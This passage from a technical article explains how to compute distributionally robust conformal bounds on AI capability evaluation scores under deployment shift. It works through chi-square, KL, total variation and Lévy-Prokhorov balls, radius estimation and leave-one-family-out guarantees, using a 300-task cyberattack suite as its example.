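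It also holds for some much larger shifts in the cases. In the first illustration, a tenth of deployment sessions came from skilled people with better tools and scored above the bound of 0.66. If the suite contained nothing like those sessions, the KL divergence between the distributions of cases is infinite. But the suite did produce scores above 0.66. If the skilled users' scores are distributed like the top tenth of the suite's scores, the KL divergence between the score distributions is only about 0.04.

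This reduces the problem of untested misuse but doesn't eliminate it. A KL ball around the scores can cover a new kind of attack only if the attack produces scores that the suite could also have produced. If the suite's tasks were so hard that no score above 0.2 was possible, the worst-case quantile would stay at or below 0.2 for any finite KL or chi-square radius, whatever the model could do on other tasks.

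If a ball lets cases move, translating it into a ball on scores requires a further assumption. Aolaritei and colleagues require the score to be Lipschitz, meaning that moving a case by some distance changes its score by at most $k$ times that distance. The radius $\varepsilon$ then becomes $k\varepsilon$ on the scores, while the share $\rho$ stays the same. In their tests with noisy images, the constant estimated from data gave a rather loose bound, so they used $k=2$, which worked in practice. Prompts to a language model are unlikely to have a useful constant, because adding one correct password to a prompt could raise an attack's score from 0.1 to 0.9. Evaluators should therefore state $\varepsilon$ directly in points of score.

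### Splitting the shift and adding structure

Using a single ball around prompts and outcomes means treating every change as equally unknown. But a developer may have logs of what people ask even if it can't grade what they achieved. Ai and Ren therefore estimate the change in the inputs, correct for it by reweighting the calibration scores, and draw an f-divergence ball only around the distribution of outcomes given the input.

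In an evaluation, the inputs are tasks or prompts, and the outcome is how far the model gets on a given prompt. User skill, tools and inference settings all affect the outcome. For instance, Doula and Mühlhäuser changed the temperature and quantization on a fixed set of questions, so the whole shift was in outcomes, and reweighting the questions would not have corrected any of it.

KL divergence shows how much the split can save, because the divergence for prompts and outcomes together is the sum of two parts:

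$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{joint}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{prompts}) + \text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outcomes given the prompt}).$$

In Ai and Ren's simulations, the outcome part was 0.01. The input part, calculated from the normal distributions they used, was 0.64 at the largest of three shifts. They ran each setting 100 times with a 90% target. Standard conformal intervals and intervals with reweighting alone covered less than 90%. The single ball, whose radius had to include both parts, often gave infinitely long intervals. The split method covered almost exactly 90% when its radius matched the true outcome shift, and stayed reasonably close to 90% when the radius was larger.

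Those results depend on conditions that capability evaluations may not meet. The reweighting still needs absolute continuity, so it provides no evidence about prompts missing from the suite. The outcome ball also has to hold for almost every prompt, not just on average. If the model always scores 0.1 on a task in testing and an expert user can get it to 0.9, the divergence for that task is infinite. With one attempt per task, the evaluator couldn't estimate the spread of outcomes on which the ball is centered.

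Gui and colleagues also shrink the ball, by constraining the shape of the shift. The worst distribution in an ordinary ball weights cases by risk, so the riskiest cases gain the most weight. Such a shift is implausible in many applications, so they ask the user for an ordering of the cases and assume that the ratio $w$ never decreases along it. The ordering can come from a rough estimate of $w$, which can get the sizes of the ratios wrong as long as it ranks the cases correctly.

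The calculation replaces the risks of the cases with the closest set of values that never decrease along the ordering, then finds the worst case in the ordinary KL ball. Gui and colleagues tested this by calibrating predictions of wine quality on white wines and applying them to red ones, with a 90% coverage target. Standard and reweighted intervals fell short of the target. With the ordinary KL ball, coverage approached 100% while the radius was still below 0.1, and the intervals were extremely wide. The constrained ball reached the target without a large increase in width.

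The same constraint could make a robust bound on capability scores much tighter, perhaps too easily. Suppose the evaluator orders the 300 tasks by how long a human expert needs for them and assumes that deployment leans towards longer tasks. If the model exceeds the bound less often on longer tasks, the non-decreasing values closest to the observed risks all equal the average risk. The worst-case shift then adds nothing to the miss rate, whatever the ball's radius. Someone who doubts the ordering has no reason to accept that result. The method also assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given prompt, or at least their average risk, stays the same in deployment.

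Hostile users are the hardest group to fit into such an ordering. An attacker who tries many prompts and keeps the ones that work gives more weight to high-scoring cases, as the unconstrained worst case does.

### Matching the ball to the claim

A reweighting ball is a reasonable choice for a claim about customers who bring familiar tasks in different proportions. A capped ratio has the advantage of being the easiest version to dispute, because a reviewer can look for a kind of task that is more than $b$ times as common in deployment as in the suite. KL and chi-square allow a few cases to become much more common as long as the average penalty stays small, but it's harder to say what evidence would count against a particular radius.

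A claim about all users has to allow for cases the suite's authors didn't think of, which suggests using total variation. The radius is then the share of sessions about which the suite provides no information. For a 90% bound, that share has to be well under 10%, which may be a defensible assumption for a general-purpose product in which most sessions are ordinary.

Even when the tasks stay the same and only the tools improve, a new tool often helps a lot with a few tasks and hardly at all with the rest. A Lévy-Prokhorov ball can describe that pattern better than an infinity-Wasserstein ball. It would also suit a company's own agents, which may have both better tools and some unfamiliar work, but it requires the evaluator to justify a second number.

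Aolaritei and colleagues could set the second number, $\rho$, directly when they created the shift themselves. They mislabelled a known share of images and used that share as $\rho$, but they had to tune the chi-square radius by trial. They had no known share to use for real wildlife photographs from new camera positions, so they mapped coverage over a grid of values for $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. Some pairs gave 90% coverage with prediction sets of about seven of the 182 possible labels. The mapping required correct labels for the new photographs, so a developer using this method would need graded sessions from deployment.

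These balls help little with a claim about attackers alone. All of the attackers' sessions could be of kinds the suite lacks, so the share of sessions with unconstrained scores could be as high as 1, which would make the total variation and Lévy-Prokhorov bounds vacuous. A KL ball could still give a bound below 0.80, but only if we assume that attackers' scores are a modest reweighting of the suite's. The developer would do better to write new tasks with professional red-teamers until the share of attacks unlike anything in the suite is small enough for a useful bound.

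## Computing the worst-case quantile

Once an evaluator has chosen a ball, the robust bound is almost as easy to compute as the ordinary one. For most balls, it is a higher score from the same sorted list. With a 90% target and a chi-square radius of 0.05, the bound for the 300-task evaluation is the 290th score instead of the 271st, which raises it from 0.42 to 0.62.

### From all distributions to one probability

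The evaluator wants the highest 90% quantile among the infinitely many distributions in the ball. To make this manageable, Cauchois and colleagues instead fix a threshold $q$ and compute its lowest coverage under any distribution in the ball.

Let $\beta$ be the share of the suite's score distribution $P_0$ that lies at or below $q$, and let $z$ be the corresponding share in deployment, which is the coverage of $q$ there. Each score above $q$ counts as one miss, whether it is just above $q$ or a complete success.

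Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and we want to know whether coverage could fall to 0.85. It could if, among the deployment distributions with 85% of their scores at or below $q$, the closest to $P_0$ is inside the ball. The closest one multiplies the probability of every score up to $q$ by 0.85/0.9 and the probability of every score above $q$ by 0.15/0.1. Any other distribution with 85% at or below $q$ becomes this one when we replace its ratio $w$ on each side of $q$ with the average on that side. This replacement can't increase the divergence, because averaging the ratio never raises a convex penalty.

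The divergence of this closest distribution depends only on $\beta$ and $z$. Call it $d(z,\beta)$, and let $r=z/\beta$ and $s=(1-z)/(1-\beta)$ be the two factors. Then

$$d(z,\beta)=\beta f(r)+(1-\beta) f(s).$$

For chi-square with $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, it simplifies to

$$\frac{(z-\beta)^2}{2\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

Coverage can therefore fall to 85% only if the divergence is at least 0.014, and to 80% only if it is at least 0.056. A ball of radius 0.05 contains distributions with 85% coverage but none with 80%.

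### The function g and its inverse

The lowest coverage in the ball is the smallest $z$ whose divergence stays within the radius:

$$g_\rho(\beta)=\min\{z\in[0,1]:\ d(z,\beta)\le\rho\}.$$

For chi-square, setting the simplified divergence equal to $\rho$ and solving for $z$ gives

$$g_\rho(\beta)=\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or zero if this is negative. At a radius of 0.05, $g_\rho(0.9)$ is 0.805. A threshold that covers 90% of the suite's distribution still covers at least 80.5% of any deployment in the ball, and in the worst deployment the scores above it are almost twice as common as in the suite.

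Cauchois and colleagues print this expression for $g$ beside $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, but it is correct for $(t-1)^2/2$, which all chi-square radii here use. The correct formula for $(t-1)^2$ has no 2 under the square root. An evaluator who measured a radius with $(t-1)^2$ and put it into the printed formula would get a bound that is higher than necessary. Aolaritei and colleagues repeat the mismatch when they describe their experiments, so their chi-square radii need the same care.

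To find the bound, the evaluator runs $g$ backwards, looking for the share of the suite's distribution that a threshold must cover so that its coverage in deployment is at least $1-\alpha$. The inverse is

$$g_\rho^{-1}(\tau)=\sup\{\beta\in[0,1]:\ g_\rho(\beta)\le\tau\},$$

and the central result of Cauchois and colleagues is that the worst-case quantile of $P_0$ at level $1-\alpha$ equals its ordinary quantile at level $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. For chi-square, solving a quadratic equation gives

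$$g_\rho^{-1}(\tau)=\frac{\tau+\rho+\sqrt{\rho^2+2\rho\,\tau(1-\tau)}}{1+2\rho}.$$

With a radius of 0.05 and a target of 0.9, the adjusted level is 0.961, so the highest 90% quantile of any distribution in the ball equals the 96.1% quantile of the suite's distribution.

The level 0.961 depends on the divergence, the radius and the target, but not on the scores, so it would be the same for a virology test as for a set of cyberattack tasks. How far the bound rises does depend on the scores. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which uses robust bounds to plan safe paths among moving obstacles in a simulator, expresses the robust bound as the ordinary bound plus a margin. In the 300-task example, that margin is 0.20 at a radius of 0.05. If the top 30 scores had all been between 0.42 and 0.45, the same radius would have added at most 0.03.

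The level rises steeply at first, roughly with the square root of the radius. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 raises the level by 3.5 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 adds only 2.6 more. This helps to explain why Aolaritei and colleagues found coverage so sensitive to the chi-square radius that they struggled to tune it precisely. Assuming a very small shift rather than none therefore has a large effect on an evaluator's bound.

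KL divergence has no such closed form, but binary search finds the level quickly. At a KL radius of 0.05, the level is 0.969, slightly higher than for chi-square.

A cap on the ratio $w$ is simpler than either. If no kind of case is more than $b$ times as common in deployment as in the test, misses are at most $b$ times as common in deployment. The evaluator can then compute an ordinary bound with miss rate $\alpha/b$. For $b=2$ and a 90% target, this is an ordinary 95% bound, which is 0.57 in the 300-task example.

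### Allowing for a finite suite

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator knows $P_0$, the distribution the suite's tasks are drawn from. In practice the evaluator has only $n$ scores, and the ball is centered on the unknown $P_0$ rather than on those scores.

The rank argument fills this gap. The share of $P_0$ at or below the $k$th-lowest score varies from one calibration set to another, but it averages at least $k/(n+1)$. The coverage of that score in deployment is at least $g_\rho$ of the share. Because $g_\rho$ is convex, its average over calibration sets is at least its value at the average share (this is Jensen's inequality). It also never decreases as its argument grows, so coverage in deployment is at least

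$$g_\rho\!\left(\frac{k}{n+1}\right).$$

The evaluator therefore takes the smallest $k$ for which this is at least $1-\alpha$. Cauchois and colleagues get the same $k$ by slightly lowering the miss rate before computing the quantile.

For the 300 tasks, that means finding the smallest $k$ with $g_\rho(k/301)\ge 0.9$:

| Chi-square radius | Level needed | Position of the score | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
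| 0 | 0.900 | 271 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 282 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.961 | 290 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 299 | 0.88 |

The correction for sample size has little effect here. An evaluator who skipped it at a radius of 0.05 would use the 289th score, and the guarantee would be 89.8% instead of 90%. The radius has a much larger effect. At a radius of 0.5, the bound depends only on the second-highest score and is above the developer's alarm level of 0.80.

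For KL and chi-square, the level needed stays below 1 at any finite radius, so with unlimited data there would always be some bound. With 300 scores, the highest usable level is 300/301, or about 0.997. The level needed is higher than that when the chi-square radius is above about 1.41 or the KL radius is above about 0.25, so no score on the list is high enough and the bound is vacuous.

The limit for KL is surprisingly low. For example, dropping all but a third of the suite's cases corresponds to a KL radius of 1.10 and a chi-square radius of 1.00. To get a 90% bound, an evaluator needs at least 218 scores at that chi-square radius, but about 1.5 million at that KL radius. The KL number is so large because the KL ball includes deployments in which a kind of score that occurs once in 1.5 million suite tasks occurs in a tenth of all sessions. This is a strong practical reason to avoid KL for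 large shifts, unless the evaluator believes that something so rare in the suite could become so common in deployment.

A stricter target also needs more scores. At a chi-square radius of 0.05, a 99% bound takes about 1,190 scores, compared with 99 when there is no shift.

The theorem assumes that the calibration scores are independent draws from $P_0$ and that the new score is independent of them, which is stronger than exchangeability. If the tasks came in families, the level of 0.961 would still be right, but the 290th score would no longer be a reliable estimate of that quantile.

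The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. The 282nd score gives either protection up to a chi-square radius of 0.01 or, with no shift, 99% confidence for the calibration set in hand, but not both. For protection up to a chi-square radius of 0.05, an evaluator needs 99% confidence that the chosen score lies above 96.1% of $P_0$. The binomial distribution gives the 296th score, six positions above the marginal answer.

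### Total variation and Lévy-Prokhorov balls

The method of Cauchois and colleagues needs a penalty that grows faster than the ratio itself, as the KL and chi-square penalties do. The total variation penalty grows only in proportion to the ratio, so the method doesn't apply, but the worst case is easier to calculate directly. In a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, the deployment distribution can differ from the suite's by moving a share $\rho$ of probability anywhere. In the worst case, all of it moves from below the threshold to above it, so coverage falls from $\beta$ to $\beta-\rho$. To keep coverage at $1-\alpha$ in deployment, the threshold has to cover $1-\alpha+\rho$ of the suite's distribution.

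In a Lévy-Prokhorov ball, every score can also rise by $\varepsilon$. A score that was just below the threshold may then end up above it, and only the scores at or below $q-\varepsilon$ are safe from this. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the lowest coverage of $q$ in the ball is

$$F_0(q-\varepsilon)-\rho,$$

where $F_0(x)$ is the share of $P_0$ at or below $x$. The worst-case quantile follows directly:

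$$q=\text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho;\,P_0)+\varepsilon.$$

The evaluator moves up the list of scores by the share $\rho$, then adds $\varepsilon$ points to the score there. When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the total variation bound.

The correction for sample size is the same as before. Averaged over calibration sets, the $k$th score plus $\varepsilon$ has coverage of at least $k/(n+1)-\rho$. For the 300 tasks and a total variation radius of 0.05, the smallest $k$ with $k/301-0.05\ge 0.9$ is 286, so the bound is the 286th score, 0.57. If every score can also rise by 0.05, the bound is 0.62. Aolaritei and colleagues publish a corrected formula that gives the 287th score, because it adds one position as a margin for rounding.

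A total variation radius above $\alpha$ makes the bound vacuous however many scores there are. With $\alpha = 0.1$, such a radius allows more than a tenth of deployment to be complete successes, so no threshold below 1 covers 90%. At a radius of exactly $\alpha$, the formula requires the 100% point of $P_0$, the highest score the suite's distribution can produce. That point can't be determined from a finite list of scores, so the bound is vacuous there too. With 300 scores the limit is slightly lower, at 300/301 − 0.9, or about 0.097. Adding tasks moves it closer to 0.1.

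This makes total variation hard to use for strict coverage targets. A 99% bound requires the evaluator to argue that less than 1% of deployment is unlike the test suite, and a 99.9% bound requires less than 0.1%. That argument is hardest to make in the safety cases where a developer would want such high coverage.

Long and colleagues extend the Lévy-Prokhorov bound so that it holds with a stated confidence for the calibration set in hand. Their formula raises the level by a further

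$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration set (they write $\beta$ for it). For 300 scores and 99% confidence this addition is about 0.088. With a share $\rho$ of 0.05, the level needed becomes 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.088, which is more than 1, so the formula gives a vacuous bound. The problem lies in the formula's general-purpose inequality, since the data are good enough for a useful bound. If the evaluator uses exact binomial probabilities instead, which Long and colleagues show to be the sharpest of three corrections for the case without shift, the answer is the 294th score plus $\varepsilon$.

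### Worst-case rates for pass/fail results

When every score is 0 or 1, a quantile is uninformative and the evaluator needs a bound on the success rate. The reduction to one probability still works. The only change is that the evaluator looks for the largest share of successes in the ball instead of the smallest share of scores below a threshold. If the model's success rate on the suite's distribution is $p$, its highest possible rate in deployment is

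$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{for chi-square},\qquad p+\rho\quad\text{for total variation},$$

up to a maximum of 1.

If a model's true success rate were 1%, it would fail all of 300 independent tasks with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So an evaluator who sees no successes in 300 such tasks can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. By the same calculation, Long and colleagues find that a 99% bound with 95% confidence requires at least 299 scores.

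A chi-square radius of 0.05 raises the 1% upper limit to about 4.1%, and a total variation radius of 0.05 raises it to 6%. These limits also hold with 95% confidence, because at these low rates the worst-case rate increases with $p$, so an upper limit on $p$ gives an upper limit on the worst-case rate.

In the graded example, the 95% upper limit on the rate of scores above 0.80 was about 2.6%. Either the chi-square ball or the total variation ball raises it to about 7.6%. The two match here by coincidence. At lower rates, the chi-square ball adds less, while the total variation ball adds the same amount.

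With no successes in a larger suite of 30,000 tasks, the upper limit on $p$ is about 0.01%, and the worst-case rate is about 0.33% for the chi-square ball and 5.01% for total variation. A hundredfold increase in testing therefore reduces the chi-square figure by a factor of about 13 but barely changes the total variation figure.

Neither ball is clearly right here. If success on the suite's distribution is truly impossible, the chi-square worst case is zero at any radius, even if the model failed only because the suite left out easier attacks. The total variation figure allows for such attacks, but nearly all of its value is the radius the evaluator chose.

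### When the true shift is larger than the radius

An evaluator who chooses too small a radius doesn't lose the guarantee all at once. Let $\rho^*$ be the true divergence of deployment from the suite. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the coverage of the $k$th score is at least

$$g_{\rho^*}\!\left(\frac{k}{n+1}\right)$$

for any finite $\rho^*$, whatever radius the evaluator used to choose $k$. The table applies this to the ordinary bound in the 300-task example and to the bound for a chi-square radius of 0.05.

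| True chi-square divergence | Coverage of the ordinary bound (0.42), at least | Coverage of the robust bound (0.62), at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.1% | 77.6% |

The robust bound covers at least 88% if the true shift is twice the radius, and at least 77.6% if it is ten times the radius. These are worst cases, and a shift towards easier or less relevant tasks could have the same divergence and raise coverage. But the evaluator can't tell which row of the table applies without knowing the true shift. If deployment includes kinds of scores that the suite could never produce, the chi-square divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

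For a total variation ball, coverage falls by one percentage point for each point by which the true share exceeds the radius. The loss of coverage from underestimating $\varepsilon$ is harder to assess because it depends on how many scores lie just below the bound. The bound of 0.62 above allowed for a share of 0.05 and a rise of 0.05. If scores rose by 0.10 instead, the bound would be sure to cover only the cases that scored 0.52 or less in testing. The 282nd score is 0.52, so coverage could fall to about 89%. Coverage could fall much further in a suite with many scores between 0.52 and 0.57.

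The ordinary interval also has a guarantee of this kind, without needing a ball. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much coverage the interval can lose under any departure from exchangeability, including dependence between cases. Swapping the new case with a calibration case shifts the distribution of the list of scores by some total variation distance, and the coverage loss is at most the average of these distances over the calibration cases. When the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases, because a swap changes two places in the list.

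If the calibration scores all come from one distribution, the factor of two is unnecessary. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short argument for this. Each new score $x$ has some probability, over random calibration sets, of being at or below the bound. Coverage is the average of that probability over new scores. Because the probability lies between 0 and 1, moving a share $\rho$ of the new scores can change the average by at most $\rho$. With a total variation of 0.05, the ordinary 90% bound in the example therefore covers at least 85%, whereas the general theorem guarantees only 80%.

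The general theorem is more useful when some tasks resemble deployment more than others. Barber and colleagues let the evaluator give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, and the guarantee uses the weighted average of the distances. Suppose 150 of the 300 tasks are new and have a total variation distance of 0.02 from deployment, while the other 150 are old and have a distance of 0.20. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to about 22 percentage points. With zero weight on the old tasks, it could fall by up to about 4, although the bound then relies on only 150 scores. The evaluator has to choose the weights without looking at the scores. If there is no shift, the weighted bound still has its full 90% coverage.

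Total variation can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose each suite task has ten milestones and each deployment task has eleven. The two sets of scores then share only the values 0 and 1, so their total variation could be close to 1 even if the model gets equally far in both. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, replace total variation with a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of scores within an interval. This distance is never larger than the total variation, and in the milestone example it could be much smaller.

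Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical usefulness of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. The loss goes to zero only if the two distributions become more alike, and more calibration data doesn't make them so. The objection also applies to the robust bound. A larger suite locates the 96.1% point of $P_0$ more precisely but provides no evidence that 96.1% was the right level.

Long and colleagues tested both kinds of bound on photographs. They calibrated with 1,000 clean images and a 90% target, then measured coverage on 49,000 images with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. The ordinary bound covered 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the most severe. They set the Lévy-Prokhorov radius so that the marginal robust bound would reach 90% at the mildest level. On images with mild motion blur, that bound averaged 90.7% coverage, but about a quarter of the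 calibration sets gave less than 90%. The version with a confidence margin kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels and weakened gradually after that. They chose the radius using the shifted images, but a developer deciding on a release has to choose it before deployment has produced any scores.

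## Setting the radius from the evaluation data alone

Before release, an evaluator may have only the scores from the evaluation suite. Cauchois and colleagues suggest setting the radius from the differences within such data. For example, if a bound already fails for tasks that take an expert less than half an hour, it will also fail in deployment when most users bring short tasks. The radius should therefore be large enough for the bound to hold for the worst-covered group.

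This approach assumes that future data may shift at least as much as groups within the present data differ. They could shift much more, and Cauchois and colleagues call the approach heuristic. But a narrower version of the argument is true. Suppose the 300 cyberattack tasks fall into 12 families of 25, such as web applications and password cracking. If a bound covers at least 90% of cases in every family, it covers at least 90% of any mixture of the families, provided scores within each family keep the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't require a radius; estimating one is an attempt to protect against other kinds of shift.

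### Searching for the worst-covered subset

The first method, Algorithm 1, starts by describing every case with a list of numerical features. A direction in feature space is a weighted sum of these features, and it puts the cases in order. The evaluator looks at subsets of cases that are next to each other in this order and make up at least a share $\delta$ of the total. Along direction $v$, the worst coverage of a threshold $q$ is

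$$\mathrm{WC}_v(q)=\min_{R:\,P(R)\ge\delta} P(S\le q \mid R),$$

where $R$ runs over those subsets.

Checking all directions together is intractable with many features, but checking one takes little computing time. Algorithm 1 therefore samples directions at random. It raises $q$ until the worst coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ along most of the sampled directions, say 95% of them. The estimated radius is the largest one whose worst-case quantile is no higher than this $q$.

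Expert time can serve as a single direction for the 300 tasks, with $\delta=1/3$. Suppose the worst-covered subset is the 100 shortest tasks, and 20 of them have scores above the ordinary bound of 0.42, so that the bound covers only 80% of them. Raising the bound to 0.57, the 286th-smallest score overall, leaves ten of the short tasks above it, which restores 90% coverage. With the correction for sample size, 0.57 is the robust bound for chi-square radii up to about 0.027, so the estimated radius is 0.027.

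The evaluator's choice of $\delta$ caps the estimated radius, whatever the data. If only a share $\alpha\delta$ of all scores are above a threshold, they can make up at most a share $\alpha$ of any subset that Algorithm 1 considers. With $\delta=1/3$ and a 90% target, the threshold never has to exceed the 96.7th percentile of the scores, so the chi-square radius is at most 0.069. With $\delta=0.1$, the radius is at most 0.41. A report that gives the estimated radius without $\delta$ leaves out what may be the main influence on it.

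The search also checked shifts that lie far outside the ball. Keeping only a third of the suite's cases gives a chi-square divergence of 1.00, while the ball's radius is 0.069. The bound protects against the subsets that the search checked because the evaluator set the threshold on them directly, but it doesn't protect against all other shifts of that size.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with enough data, coverage in these subsets is close to the target or better along most directions. But the possible shortfall shrinks slowly. For $d$ features and $n$ cases, it is roughly proportional to

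$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln n}{\delta n}}.$$

With four features, 300 tasks and $\delta=1/3$, this is 0.48, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Even if the constant were 1, reducing the shortfall to two percentage points would take nearly 400,000 tasks. For an evaluation of ordinary size, the theorem suggests that the method is sensible but gives no usable guarantee. It also doesn't address whether the future shift will be within the estimated radius.

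In an evaluation suite, the natural features are task family, difficulty, the language of the prompt or code, and the tools available to the model. Random directions make little sense for these features. A random direction might add 0.3 for Python tasks and subtract 0.7 for each unit of expert time, so the order of the tasks would depend on whether the unit was a minute or an hour. With so few features, it's better to check meaningful groups directly, such as each task family, each language, short tasks, and tasks with internet access. A reviewer can then see which group set the radius and argue about whether deployment could consist mainly of that group.

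### Finding one bad direction by regression

Algorithm 2 replaces the thousands of random directions with a single fitted direction. The evaluator splits the tasks in two and fits a linear regression of scores on features to the first half. The fitted weights give the direction along which scores rise fastest. On the second half, the evaluator raises the threshold until it covers 90% of every large enough subset along that direction, then finds the radius as before.

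This is faster, but the proof that it works needs stronger assumptions. One direction has to be the worst at every threshold, and the whole distribution of scores has to move upwards along it. Cauchois and colleagues show that this holds for prediction errors when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise grows in one direction. With some further conditions, coverage approaches the target in all the subsets as the amount of data grows. They admit that these conditions are awkward for a method whose appeal is that it assumes little about the data.

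Capability scores could easily violate these assumptions. Suppose a hint raises every score by 0.05, while a debugger raises one score in 20 from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. The debugger raises the average by only 0.035, so the regression gives it less weight than the hint, even though only the debugger produces alarming scores. The split also leaves very little data. With 150 tasks in the second half and $\delta=1/3$, the sixth-highest score in a group of 50 could set the bound.

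### How well the estimated radii worked

In a simulation with ten input variables, Cauchois and colleagues sampled 5,000 directions with $\delta=1/3$ and then shifted the mean of one variable by two standard deviations. As they made the prediction model less accurate, the ordinary intervals lost much of their coverage, while the robust intervals kept theirs over a fairly wide range of model errors. When the model was correct, the robust intervals were only slightly longer than the ordinary ones.

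Cauchois and colleagues also ran a harder test on real data. They used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar had built by carefully repeating the original procedures. Cauchois and colleagues trained a network on 70% of each original dataset, calibrated on the remaining 30%, and measured coverage on the new images. Ordinary prediction sets had 88% coverage instead of 95% on CIFAR-10, and 80% instead of 90% on ImageNet. The sets also fell short on an extended version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

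The robust sets covered more in all three cases and were not much larger. The results were similar whether the radius came from random directions, from regression, or from a classifier trained to separate high scores from low ones. Cauchois and colleagues found this agreement notable because each method assumes some structure for the shift that the remade datasets probably don't have.

The coverage losses also imply a chi-square divergence of at least 0.052 for CIFAR-10 and 0.056 for ImageNet, even though both remakes were careful attempts to reproduce the original dataset. Images are a weak guide to cyberattack tasks, but anyone proposing a smaller radius for a capability evaluation should explain why real use would resemble the suite more closely than these remakes resembled their originals. By that standard, the estimate of 0.027 from the short tasks is too low.

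Two other experiments often cited alongside these did not test how to estimate a radius. For the nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the shifts they imposed. This brought average coverage above the 95% target on five datasets where ordinary intervals had failed. The actual divergence was between 0.02 and 0.05 on four of the five. On the fifth, a dataset on noise from aircraft wings, it was 3.65, or 365 times the radius. The robust bound held there because the shift, though large, was not in a direction that did much harm. Several of the four remaining datasets from the original nine also had divergences above the radius, and coverage was not reliably restored.

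In their wildlife-photograph test, Aolaritei and colleagues obtained sets of about seven labels using values of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ taken from the test results. They tried $\varepsilon$ up to 2, on a scale of negative log probability, and $\rho$ up to 0.02, so a Lévy-Prokhorov ball can describe a real shift without being uselessly large.

Aolaritei and colleagues considered the two algorithms for their chi-square comparison but rejected them as relatively complex to compute and dependent on restrictive assumptions. They instead tuned the radius by trial, despite its sensitivity. They list automatic estimation of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ as future work, so their own method has no equivalent of Algorithm 1.

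### Leaving out one family or one suite

Groups of tasks can also stand in for future tasks. The evaluator sets a bound with one family left out, checks how well it holds on that family, and repeats this for every family. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a guarantee for a new "environment", such as a new electrode in a brain-chemistry experiment. In that setting, the researcher has to refit a prediction model with each environment left out in turn. A capability score needs no prediction model, so the calculation is short.

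For each family $j$ with $n_j$ tasks, find the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n_j+1)\rceil$ and call it $b_j$. Sort these $K$ family bounds and take the one in position

$$\lceil(1-\gamma)(K+1)\rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ is the acceptable chance of failure. The result is a quantile of quantiles. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, it covers at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the tasks in a new family.

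With 12 families of 25 tasks, each family's bound is its second-highest score, the 24th in ascending order. For $\gamma=0.1$, the position among families is 0.9 × 13 rounded up, or 12, so the overall bound is the largest family bound. If the two highest scores on web applications were 0.88 and 0.79, and no other family had a second-highest score above 0.79, the overall bound would be 0.79. This is just below the alarm level, whereas the ordinary bound for another task from the same mix is 0.42.

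More tasks per family would help locate each $b_j$, but a 90% guarantee still needs at least nine families. In experiments on brain chemistry and species classification, Duchi and colleagues found that such bounds can be wider than necessary, and they propose using a little information from the new environment to narrow the bounds.

An evaluator can get a radius from the same exercise. Suppose the bound set on the other 275 tasks misses seven of the 25 web tasks. Coverage on the web tasks is then 72% instead of 90%, which implies a chi-square divergence of at least 0.18. Comparing coverage at one threshold is safer than estimating the chi-square or KL divergence between the two lists of scores, because that estimate is infinite if even one score in the left-out family doesn't appear among the other tasks.

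This radius is noisy when families are small. If all 12 families were alike, each would average 2.5 misses, but there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one had five or more. Five misses imply a radius of 0.056, as large as the shift between the two ImageNet test sets. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) suggests that stability checks across distributions need a correction for multiple testing, as ordinary significance tests do. Testing more groups tends to raise the radius, so the error is usually on the cautious side, but the radius then depends partly on the number of groups tested.

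The conclusion can also depend on very few tasks. In the 300-task example, the robust bound crosses 0.80 at a chi-square radius of about 0.29. Seven misses in the worst family give a radius of 0.18 and nine give 0.38, so the developer's reassurance would depend on two web tasks. For a claim about new families, the bound from Duchi and colleagues is easier to defend because it comes with a stated probability and needs no ball.

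An evaluator can use whole suites instead of families after running the same model on several suites and grading the results on the same scale. Leaving out a suite is a better test than leaving out a family, since different authors probably chose different tasks, graders and levels of difficulty. But the evaluator will have few suites. With five, the largest suite bound holds for a sixth with probability 5/6, or 83%. A 90% guarantee requires nine suites, and a 99% guarantee requires 99. If the suites share tasks, five of them may provide less evidence than five independent suites would.

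All these probabilities depend on the new family or suite being exchangeable with the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for a claim about the next suite a similar team will write, but much harder to accept when the new "suite" is a year of public use.

### Treating differences between suites as random

Using a worst-case ball means assuming that the shift will raise the frequency of exactly those cases where the bound fails. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) considers a milder possibility, in which many small random changes raise some frequencies and lower others.

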